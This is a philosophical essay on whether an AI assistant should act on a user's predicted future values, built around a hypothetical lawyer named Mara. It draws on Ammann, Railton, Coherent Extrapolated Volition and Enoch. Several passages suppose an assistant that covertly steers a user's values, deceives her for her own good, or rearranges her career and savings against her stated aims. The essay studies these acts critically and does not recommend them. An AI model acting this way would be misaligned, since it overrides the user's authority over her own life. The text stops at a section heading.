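# Should Advanced AI Respect People's Own Process of Value Change or Shortcut It?

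## What a shortcut to someone's future values would be

Value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake. Most people go through it. A child who wanted to be a vet may grow up wanting to play the violin, and new parents may care less about an old ambition. An AI system that knows someone well might foresee such a change and act on the new values before the person holds them. This would be a shortcut, because the system would reach the supposed result of the person's value change without the person going through it. Whether a system should do this is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. It also reopens older disputes in philosophy about autonomy and about paternalism, which means interfering with someone, or deciding for them, for their own good.

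Mara is 34, a lawyer, and set on becoming a partner at her firm. Her AI assistant has handled her calendar and drafts, and she has often complained to it late at night. She doesn't suspect it, but the assistant predicts with 90 percent confidence that after five more years she would prefer teaching and be glad of the change.

### What the assistant could do

The simplest course is for the assistant to serve Mara's present aim by drafting her memos, finding her clients and keeping quiet about teaching. Even this apparently respectful course can affect her values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a system which satisfies current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to rethink them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the harm formally. A system that learns only from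 a user's past gives no weight to the user's future selves, and in the model, stronger anchoring to old preferences lowers the population's utility. Updating the system's picture of its users faster may offset part of this loss. The assistant therefore has reason to keep listening to Mara, but hardly any to act on values she doesn't yet hold.

It could also give her information and ask her questions. For example, it could describe a teacher's week, ask which parts of her job she would keep if the money were the same, or point out that she has volunteered to train the new associates three years in a row. Mara would then revise her values herself, if she revised them at all.

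Telling her the verdict, "You will want to teach," is a different act because it gives her a conclusion without the experiences that would have led her there. A forecast about a person can also affect what it forecasts once she knows of it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 participants, based on a philosophical puzzle about prediction. Box A held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already settled, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the first experiment, 41 percent still took only Box B, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had settled the contents. In the second, the figures were 42 to 45 percent, compared with 15 percent. No real prediction took place, and participants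 chose without hearing what the system had supposedly predicted.

In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. When the system always predicted "both boxes", more and more of them took both, which Naito and Shirado interpreted as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who keep finding Box B empty have good reason to take both. The payoff also depended on the prediction, whereas Mara's happiness in a classroom does not. A more limited finding does apply to her case: many people change how they reason about a choice when they think a machine has foreseen it, and Mara's assistant, unlike the one in the experiment, does know her.

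Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to hers in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each facing a real decision, such as law school or medical school. Some talked for seven to ten minutes with an AI-generated version of themselves, thirty years older, who had taken one of the two paths and was happy with it. Others met a future self for each path. Of those who met only the first option's future self, 18.4 percent moved towards that option, compared with 8.1 percent of a control group. That is about seven people against three, and the difference was not statistically significant. Meeting both selves changed more minds, 34.2 percent compared with 10.8 percent of the control group, and changed them in both directions. So the number of minds an assistant changes is a poor measure of how far it has overstepped. A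 third version added a future self living a life the system had generated from the participant's stated goals, and 20 percent chose that life. It is hard to say whether those people gained an option or were pushed towards one, and the same would be true of Mara if nobody had ever mentioned teaching to her.

The assistant could then steer Mara or alter her directly. It could fill her feed with contented ex-lawyers and respond more warmly whenever she explains something well. The most extreme version would be a drug or an implant that makes her love classrooms overnight. No sharp line separates the mild versions from ordinary influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers findings from psychology and economics that people form preferences through interaction. For example, patients favour a treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate,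 and asking people what they prefer helps shape their answer. If that is right, any assistant Mara uses will influence her values, but she can have one that doesn't aim at a particular result, or one whose influence she can see and resist.

Researchers can test for the cruder kinds of steering. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), simulated users state a highly unconventional value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and face a decision in which following it would cost them money. The benchmark scores whether the assistant follows that value or nudges the user toward the financially better option. Mara's stated aim is conventional and the nudge would lead to something less so, but in both cases the assistant would be steering someone away from what they said they wanted.

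Finally, the assistant could arrange her affairs to suit the values it expects her to have later, without trying to change the ones she has now. It would let a large client go elsewhere, turn down the committee seat she needs to make partner, and move her savings into a fund for a teaching certificate.

Telling, steering and arranging are different kinds of shortcut. Telling Mara the conclusion skips the process of working it out but leaves her free to dismiss it. Steering or altering her produces the new values by bypassing her judgment. Arranging makes her life suit the new values while she still holds the old ones.

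### Beliefs, willpower and values

Much good advice changes what people want without changing their values. Suppose Mara wants the partnership because she thinks partners go home at six. The assistant shows her how late partners send emails, and she loses interest. She still cares about her evenings, but she no longer believes that becoming a partner would keep them free.

Or suppose she has resolved to finish a brief by Friday but spends Thursday night watching cooking videos. If she earlier asked the assistant to lock the video app, it helps her overcome weakness of will by locking it. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with momentary wants at one level and long-term commitments and values at others. Here her want conflicts with her commitment, and the assistant helps her keep a commitment she already has.

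Value change is different. Mara takes on a trainee and finds that she cares more about whether the trainee understands a case than about winning it. Two years later, she no longer cares about the title of partner, although everything she believed about it was true.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar division with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them, falsely, that the land is degraded scrub. It might distort their value judgment by pressing them into the view that economic needs come first, without misstating any facts. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment in their name that fails to say what they think. An assistant that corrects a misunderstanding does none of these things.

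They then used AI classifiers to grade 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The scale for value judgments runs from the assistant helping users clarify their own values to users handing over moral judgment entirely. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The classifiers detected no conversation in which the assistant had distorted someone's value judgment, but this is weak reassurance, because a transcript seldom shows what the user's own values were. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received more approval than the baseline. So if Mara were pleased with her assistant, that would be little evidence that it was treating her well.

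Some shifts in what people say they want may not be changes in their values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines repeated judgments about who should receive a kidney, in which some participants relied on fewer features of the cases in later sessions. They may have been settling on a view, or they may have stopped considering all the details. An assistant that extrapolates from Mara's complaints during a bad quarter has the same difficulty telling whether her values have changed.

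### The Value Change Problem

Nora Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023) began a series of essays on what she calls the Value Change Problem. The problem has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. Her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change.

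Ammann's main argument for malleability starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a view on everything they will encounter, so people must sometimes form an attitude to something new. A critic can reply that the attitude was latent all along. Ammann answers by asking whether it could have developed differently. A child who hates violence may grow into a pacifist, or into someone who wants a strong state to keep the peace. If both were possible, the child did not already hold either view in latent form.

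Another critic, commenting on the series, held that a person's ultimate values are exactly the ones they don't want to change, and that only their view of how to serve those values changes. Ammann had already argued that one can always invent a deeper constant, such as pleasure, to explain a shift, and that a theory that can explain any shift this way predicts nothing. That counts against the general claim, but a particular change could still be about means. If Mara has only ever wanted to be useful, and teaching turns out to be the way to do that, the assistant is closer to correcting a belief than to anticipating a new value.

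Ammann illustrates legitimate and illegitimate value change with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that his jazz-loving friend hears something he is missing, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in the process. Ammann judges legitimacy by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She places a third person, Finley, between the two. Finley became obsessed with jazz through videos recommended by an algorithm. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the platform had its own reasons for recommending the videos.

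Cases like Finley's are common. One reader pointed out that people absorb the values of any group they join, mostly without noticing, and few would call all of that illegitimate. The same reader noted that antidepressants can chemically change what someone cares about, and many patients are right to take them. Ammann presents the criterion as provisional and names parenting and education as the places to test it. The criterion still rules out covert steering by the assistant and allows questions and information. It doesn't rule out arranging Mara's affairs, because at first none of her values change. The objection there is that she has lost what the philosopher David Enoch calls sovereignty, the actual say over her own life.

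Ammann's *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* points out that a system can improve its predictions by modelling people better or by making them easier to predict. An assistant that guesses what its user wants for dinner would score well if the user came to want burger and fries every night, even if nobody intended that change. A commenter on the essay disputes part of this mechanism, arguing that most recommendation systems look only one step ahead, and that a system that plans over many steps might do better by making people less predictable. The commenter still thinks the underlying problem is worse than Ammann suggests, because even a designer who wanted only the user's good would have to specify which value changes are legitimate. A system trained on a faulty specification would learn to exploit the fault.

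The opposite risk is that AI prevents legitimate change. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people who state a value as a metric attend to what the metric captures and stop noticing the rest. Students focused on their grade average, for example, may forget about curiosity. If an assistant picks George's next hobby by optimizing for the values he already has, he is less likely to come across something he doesn't yet know how to value. For Mara, reducing one risk can increase the other, because an assistant that promotes teaching may cause a change that isn't her own, while one that focuses on the partnership may prevent a change that would have been her own.

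A reader objected that some changes might fail the test of process and still be acceptable. Suppose that Mara today would approve of a change, and so would an idealized Mara, the person she would be after some specified improvement such as fuller information or longer reflection, but nobody can stop the change once it starts, as when someone crosses a hanging bridge on which halting midway is dangerous. Ammann sees the appeal of this objection, but she doubts that there is a single idealized Mara to consult, or that anyone knows how to consult her. She also admits that her criterion would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she keeps it because she fears that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. The bridge example does show that a change can be legitimate without an exit at every step, but the person on the bridge chose to walk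 onto it. Mara, who wants the partnership, has made no such choice, and so far only her predicted future self approves of the change.

### If the prediction is right

Many objections to shortcuts are about error. The assistant may be wrong, and it puts the chance of that at one in ten. Its maker may profit from certain predictions. "Better values" may mean whatever the maker thinks is better. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which asks when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, also asks who has the standing to define flourishing. A subtler problem is that the forecast describes Mara after five more years of practice. If the assistant moves her into a classroom at 34, she will not have had those years, and the forecast doesn't show that she would be glad.

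The prediction may be correct, the shortcut may bring Mara to the same values, and those values may be better than her present ones by whatever standard is right. If no objection remains in that case, respect for her own process was only ever a precaution against mistakes, and it should weaken as predictions improve. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers a parallel case for whole societies. It argues that even if an AI could foresee every consequence of its own deployment, imposing outcomes would still bypass the recognized procedures through which people challenge decisions. But Mara's career is not a public decision, and no such procedure governs it. Her being glad later can't settle the matter either, since Elsa is presumably glad of her jazz. If the assistant is right about Mara and acts today, what could she fairly complain about?

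## How idealized preferences are defined and where the definitions fail

The assistant has forecast what Mara will prefer at 39, but judging whether those preferences are better for her requires a standard. Many philosophers and AI researchers would use her idealized preferences, the ones an idealized version of her would have. The idealization procedure is whatever improvement turns her actual preferences into the idealized ones.

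Formally, the idealizing view is that X is valuable for a person A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after procedure P. The word "because" means that A's informed approval gives X its value for A. Someone who thinks friendship is good whatever anyone feels about it may also expect well-informed people to favour it, since they would notice that it is good, but that person treats informed approval only as a sign of value.

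The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who long leaned towards the idealizing view but came to doubt it, collects cases that show its appeal. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without feelings, and he would stop caring if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would reject that passion if she realized this. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, knowing that the money could save several lives, and he would give it away if he pictured those lives more vividly. All three seem to be mistaken about what to care about, and the idealizing view can explain how without assuming that values exist independently of people.

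Only Alfred, though, is simply wrong about the facts. Denny already knows what the donation would do, so calling his choice a mistake assumes that a vivid picture should count for more than a faint one. Correcting Betty means discarding something she values because of its origin. P therefore has to determine which of a person's conflicting attitudes should take priority, as well as correct false beliefs.

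### From full information to an ideal adviser

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what they would want if they accurately foresaw the consequences of everything they might do. A LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88 traces the idea from Sidgwick through John Rawls to proposals for AI. The best-known modern versions are full-information accounts, such as the one Richard Brandt gave in 1979. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* describes Brandt's account as a utilitarianism that measures utility by how well a life satisfies the desires the person would have if fully informed.

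*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) shows why the definition gained more and more conditions. If whatever I desire is good for me, then a strong drug is good for me as long as I want it and don't know its long-term effects. So the definition must count only what I would desire if I knew about the drug. A sensible desire also depends on the alternatives, so I must know about every life open to me and be able to understand that information. Facts about a life, like facts about a film, don't tell me how it would affect me, so I must also have experienced each of those lives. Finally, I must be good at choosing means to my ends. A person who meets all these conditions is hardly me. If I am a labourer with no schooling and my informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, his wish for a hard problem has little bearing on what would make my life go well.

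In 1986, Peter Railton revised the definition to make the informed self an adviser. A person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. This also solves a problem that crazy88 and a co-author point out: somebody who knows every film's starting time has no desire to look the times up, but would advise a less informed self to do so. Under Railton's definition, Mara's good is what a fully informed Mara would want the 34-year-old at the law firm to want, which may differ from what she would want for herself.

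Shemmer objects that the adviser needs some standard for turning her own desires into advice. Suppose the informed Mara has had a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. She would like the actual Mara to follow her, but the actual Mara has no reason to. Telling the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer instead proposes a minimal autonomy constraint, under which the adviser may give only advice that the person could, in principle, reasonably accept. Advice meets this constraint if someone the person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. An assistant that had a forecast but no reasons would therefore fail, though an assistant might pass without asking Mara if its reasons would persuade her old mentor.

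### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky carried the idea into AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he proposed it as the starting point for a superintelligence acting on behalf of all humankind. He separates a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, and his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The proposal is to work out humanity's volition as it would be under a series of conditions, which he gives in what he calls poetic terms:

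- "Knew more" covers cases like Fred's, where a fact would change the choice.
- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" brings in people's wishes about their own character. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is no part of his volition.
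- "Had grown up farther together" means modelling people as they influence each other, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the system to leave options open wherever humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't made yet.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns agreement between people. This isn't a majority vote, and a strong, clear wish of 10 percent might counter a weak, confused wish of 60 percent.
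- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" leaves out any desire that a person would not want counted.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

Fred's values might not change if he knew more and thought faster, but they could change a great deal if he became the person he wished he were or grew up further with others. Yudkowsky calls the extent of this change the distance of an extrapolation. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. Mara's love of teaching is probably at a medium distance if it takes five years to develop.

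That matters because Yudkowsky thinks a helpful human should stop at the short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that, since people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too inclined to meddle in others' lives for their own good. He adds that different precautions apply to machines. Neither reason would apply to a system that predicted well and had no urge to meddle, so his rule for friends doesn't settle what Mara's assistant may do.

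His treatment of distant selves is more useful here. He writes that if our far-future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, we have good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. In the same essay he moved such rules out of the initial design and treated them as guesses about what a good future would contain. Applied to Mara, the principle would let her assistant warn her before she did something that permanently closed off teaching, but would not let it turn down her committee seat.

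Mara's assistant has only a forecast, which is also different from an extrapolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, rejects asking an AI what people will believe in a thousand years, because people left to themselves might by then have tried to modify their own brains and accidentally left everyone blissed out. An extrapolation has to count only changes in a valid direction, and Arbital names three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Five years of overwork might bring Mara round to teaching through insight or through exhaustion, and the assistant's 90 percent forecast includes both.

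Even a perfect extrapolation could permit actions that people would object to now. *Position* (2026) notes that if idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception, a system following the proposal would deceive. *Position* instead proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and adherence to predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish could override. Under those standards, the assistant could not trick Mara into teaching, even if her idealized self would thank it.

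### Full information as a neutral standard

Everything so far depends on the choice of P. Carlsmith considers three ways to justify that choice: without reference to the person's attitudes, by reference to the attitudes she has, or by reference to the attitudes she would have once idealized.

Full information is the obvious candidate for a neutral standard, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn, and what she wants is up to her. The problem is that such a being would be more like a god than a well-read human. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of frolicking puppies instead would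 be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but for now he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or gone badly wrong. An ant could in theory also become a galaxy-sized mind, and it would be strange to treat that mind's wishes as the truth about what is good for the ant.

Connie Rosati had raised a more concrete form of this worry. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, an adviser would need empathy to fully grasp how a blunt person hurts her friends. If the blunt person has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also argued that no single adviser could appreciate every life. Appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of person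 from appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness, and someone who could do both would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this makes such an adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove one impossible. He adds that Rosati's arguments don't apply to accounts that ask only for what a person is capable of knowing. Mara could partly meet that much lower standard herself by spending a term in a classroom.

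David Sobel's objections, from 1994, concern how anyone could get all that experience. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example that after several first kisses, nobody can experience another as someone who has never been kissed. An adviser might avoid this problem by living each life in turn, losing her memory after each, and recovering all the memories at the end. But she would then judge each life from a viewpoint quite unlike the one she had while living it, and the process might drive her mad. Her idealized selves at different times might also disagree. Having known perfection, she might even regard an ordinary life as we would regard severe brain damage, and advise her actual self that she would be better off dead.

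In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author respond to the objections by proposing a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia, and the voting would combine their views. They concede that the "better off dead" objection may still apply, and that the result could depend on which versions are included. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern instead rejects the objections' premise that the judge must never err, a standard nobody applies to career advisers.

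### The same experiences in a different order

The amnesia was supposed to stop one life from influencing the next. Without it, reflection may be path dependent, meaning that its end point depends on the order of experiences. Suppose Mara divides her concern between family and work and gives family a weight of 0.5. Working in a hospice moves that weight halfway from its current value towards 1, and founding a company moves it halfway towards 0.

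| Order | Start | After the first experience | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice, then company | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Company, then hospice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Mara has the same two experiences in either order, but she ends up putting work first in one order and family first in the other. If her starting weight on family is w, hospice work changes it to (1 + w)/2 and founding a company changes it to w/2. She therefore ends at (1 + w)/4 if hospice work comes first and (2 + w)/4 if the company does, a difference of a quarter whatever the value of w. Repeating the experiences wouldn't remove the dependence on order. If she kept alternating, her weight on family would approach a cycle of one third after each company and two thirds after each period of hospice work. A parliament with one member from each row of the table would have an average weight of 0.5, which is where she started.

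These numbers are invented, and order would make no difference under a different rule, such as one where the hospice added 0.1 and the company subtracted 0.1. Which rule is closer to how people change is an empirical question. Carlsmith guesses that people's reflection is fairly sensitive to where it starts. If it is also sensitive to order, there may be no single set of values that Mara would hold with full information. An assistant that arranged her experiences could then largely decide what she came to value, even if every experience was genuine and it never told her anything false.

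### Letting the person choose the procedure

If no procedure is privileged in itself, Mara's own attitudes might pick one. This fits the spirit of the view, and Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating as we wish works this way. But she may be torn about how to think as well as about what to want. She might trust lists of pros and cons on Monday and her gut by Friday. She can't settle this by using the best procedure, because she is torn about which procedure is best. A group that disagrees about voting rules has the same problem if it tries to settle the matter by a vote. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the general point that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and conflict in the same way.

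It is also unclear why attitudes about procedure should be decisive. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would give the wish more weight than the desire to see the co-worker suffer, but the wish is also a desire, and being about another desire doesn't by itself give it authority.

Worse, if Mara's present attitudes determine the procedure, she can't be wrong about it. Suppose she endorses making her values strictly consistent, and then learns that this would mean giving up her loyalty to a difficult brother. She might reasonably doubt the procedure as a result, but on this version of the view she would have to give up the loyalty. Someone else might endorse a procedure that locks in their current opinions before they learn anything new, and on this version that wouldn't be a mistake.

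The natural response, that such people would choose differently if they were more idealized, is circular because P was supposed to define what counts as idealized. Requiring only that a person who had gone through P would approve of having done so is far too weak a test. Elsa, whose cult made her love jazz, may well approve of the cult's methods, and a competent brainwasher would make sure his victims described the experience as enlightenment.

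Kanwal and Tran's formal account of alignment has a version of this problem. Its reflective endorsement constraint measures how dissatisfied a person would be with the course of events, judged by her preferences at the time of evaluation. They acknowledge that the result depends on when she is evaluated. It also depends on how she acquired those preferences. A system that reshaped Mara until she was content could do well on this constraint, so the constraint can't protect her unless something else rules out the reshaping.

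Adding more checks only postpones the problem. If Mara's good is whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years of thought, one can ask why not a hundred copies, a million years, or a second team to check the first. People running a real inquiry have to stop somewhere, so they can reasonably choose an arbitrary point. An arbitrary stopping point is harder to justify in a definition of what is valuable, because a longer process might have exposed a mistake.

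### Why idealize at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch challenges the reason for idealizing preferences at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a better battery couldn't make it more accurate. Enoch argues that idealizing preferences is like improving the watch. It makes sense if better-informed preferences track values that exist independently, which defenders of the idealizing view deny. If they use actual preferences instead, their view gives bad results when people want the wrong things out of ignorance. If they idealize only to avoid such results, the move looks ad hoc. He grants that someone who openly sets out to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

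Sobel, although a critic of full-information accounts, thinks Enoch missed the best reason for idealizing, which is that a desire based on a false picture of a thing is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. On his view, idealizing does track facts, namely ordinary facts about what an option would be like. Somebody testing which ice cream you like best, for example, will have you clean your palate between flavours and will vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. These steps ensure that your preference is a response to the ice cream, without assuming that one flavour is the right answer.

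This is a good reply, and it would justify telling Mara what teaching is like or letting her try it, but it gives much less support to the parts of an idealization that make people kinder, more consistent or more like the people they wish they were. The ice cream test is also easier than the choice of a life because, as Norlin remarks, the way people live can change their tastes, while eating liquorice ice cream doesn't. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't supply an accurate view of the options.

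### Convergence, vagueness and small steps

Defenders can hope that the problem of order goes away because enough reflection, by any sensible route, leads to much the same place. Coherent Extrapolated Volition doesn't need agreement on everything. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would, after extrapolation, object to being turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. Arbital suggests that if people's extrapolated wishes had nothing in common, the designers probably picked a silly way to extrapolate. It also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because the definition that passed would probably be the one whose flaws were best hidden. *Positive Alignment*, by contrast, doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent end point that anyone could extrapolate.

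One of Carlsmith's readers disputed the idea that we lose nothing by looking for convergence if there turns out to be none. People who are unsure what they value have little to lose, but someone with firm convictions could end up trading them for the output of a more or less arbitrary procedure. Mara has wanted the partnership for years, so she would be taking that risk.

Another reply is to accept that the answer is vague. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are still bald. Carlsmith allows that his possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so eating bricks would be a mistake for him. This seems right, and it means the idealizing view still works for gross errors. If Mara were about to put her savings into a fraud, every version of her worth consulting would object. But her possible selves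 are most likely to disagree about the choice between law and teaching, because both are decent lives that suit different sides of her.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggests going in small steps. People would first make modest improvements that they already trust, such as removing threats that leave them no time to think, and then decide how to continue from that slightly better position, rather than trusting a galaxy-sized mind. For Mara, this might mean a month's rest, then a conversation with some teachers, then a decision about whether to try a term. Nobody has to defer to a stranger, and she can stop if the next step looks wrong.

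Christiano acknowledges that once people have fixed the most obvious problems, they face hard questions about which further changes are improvements, and that even the early steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Small steps also don't remove path dependence. The Mara who gives family a weight of 0.5 might approve of starting with either the hospice or the company. She could then approve of each later step, and the two chains would still end on opposite sides of 0.5. The method does offer a safeguard against ending up somewhere that no earlier Mara would have agreed to go. A system that jumped straight to the end would have to rely on predictions of what she would approve at each step.

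### Values made or discovered

How much these failures matter for a shortcut depends on metaethics, the study of what claims about value are about. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values. He thinks that what he would want under various ideal conditions is worth knowing, much like a wise friend's opinion, but that he still has to choose which of his hypothetical selves to listen to. A friend of his was distressed at the thought that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every idealization procedure led to it.

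If reflection makes the answer in this way, there may be no single answer for an assistant to skip to before Mara has reflected. She may be able to become several different people, each with a fair claim to be her considered self, and an assistant that chose the teacher would be making the decision it claimed to predict. But if all acceptable routes led to teaching, a system could in principle work that out in advance, and only someone who agreed with Carlsmith about the friend and Voldemort would still call the matter open. The system would still need to know which routes were acceptable, and *The Specification Trap* argues that no amount of behavioural data can establish that. It adds that people might reason their way to different values in a world that AI has transformed than in one without it, so the designers would also have to decide which world Mara was reflecting in.

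Suppose instead that values are discovered, and that teaching would be the better life for Mara whatever she or any idealized version of her thinks. Her reflection is then a way of finding this out, and if the two orders of experience lead her to different conclusions, at least one conclusion is wrong. *The Specification Trap* describes alignment on this view as an estimation problem, and a machine might estimate better and sooner than she can. A shortcut could then give her the right values, and if she still objected, her objection would have to be about who decided.

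## Whether acting on better values can violate autonomy

A complaint about who decided is a complaint about autonomy, which can mean at least two things. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates them with an example. He asks for the salt at dinner, and his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass it. He understands the risk, says that it is his body and his life, and asks again. None of his deep commitments depends on how salty his dinner is, but if she still refuses, she violates his sovereignty by taking over a decision that belongs to him.

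Two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion illustrate non-alienation, or living in line with one's own deep commitments. One is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection, and the other is afraid of needles. Giving either patient the transfusion would override a decision, but Enoch thinks it would be worse to override the Christian Scientist, because doing so would also attack a commitment close to the core of who she is. The anxious patient may see his fear as something to get over. If both lose consciousness, neither is making a decision any more, and Enoch sees no serious problem with treating the anxious patient. But the Christian Scientist still has her commitment, and the transfusion would go against it.

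The difference can't be explained by whether the patients would have agreed if awake, since neither would have. It remains even if we suppose that both would drop their objections if they were fully rational, and even if the Christian Scientist is perfectly happy afterwards that the doctor saved her. So predicted gratitude can't be what makes an intervention respectful, though it is much of the justification an assistant could offer from a forecast.

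Enoch explains what makes a commitment deep using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between ordinary desires and desires about desires. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse the transfusion and to remain someone who would refuse it, whereas the anxious patient may well wish he didn't want to refuse.

### When imagined consent counts

Someone who shortcuts a person's value change can claim that she would agree to it if she knew more, or if she had already changed. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which seems to matter in medicine. Doctors may give blood to an unconscious patient partly because she would have said yes.

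Critics have two doubts about appealing to imagined consent. First, consent is a power that has no effect until someone uses it. Second, imagined consent seems redundant. If a patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already seems to justify it.

Enoch sets out the charge of redundancy in steps. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent, and she would consent because of her reasons. It is therefore permissible because of those reasons, so her hypothetical consent is redundant. He rejects only the last step. A material's solubility in water may be the best explanation of some biological fact even though several different physical structures can make a material soluble, since any of them would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might agree out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy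 paper. The doctor needn't know which, because the transfusion is permissible as long as she would agree.

This reply works less well when the imagined condition is "if she had been rational", because asking what she would consent to if rational may already be asking what she has reason to do. Imagining someone as wiser or kinder has the same weakness, since saying that a much-improved Mara would consent mostly repeats the claim that her new values would be good.

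Enoch thinks the answer to the doubt about unused powers depends on why actual consent matters. If it matters because it keeps a person's life in line with their commitments, imagined consent can do the same. A doctor who leaves the unconscious Christian Scientist untreated is honouring a commitment the patient really has. But imagined consent can't replace actual consent when consent matters because it gives someone the last say. If Enoch has decided to have salt, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Similarly, a government that ruled in accordance with everyone's deepest commitments but gave nobody a vote would still be a dictatorship.

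Sovereignty leaves some room for interpretation. If a composer's score contains an obvious slip, an orchestra that corrects it may be respecting her authority over the piece. Handing Fred the box with the diamond when he has pointed at the wrong one is much the same. But if the composer is in the room and insists that the note is right, the orchestra can't change it and claim to respect her authority.

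Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent relies on commitments that people already have. The imagined conditions are supposed to reveal these commitments and filter out passing fears and temptations. A forecast of value change describes commitments that someone doesn't have yet. The philosopher Sarah Moss suggested to Enoch the case of an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have lost his faith if he had been awake. Enoch isn't sure what to say about it, but he suspects that the imagined situation may only hide a real commitment. That seems the better reading. If waking the man would have changed his mind, he is still a believer while unconscious. Likewise, a prediction that Mara will love teaching is little evidence of what she is committed to at 34, so it can't show that a life arranged around teaching would fit those commitments.

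### What each shortcut takes away

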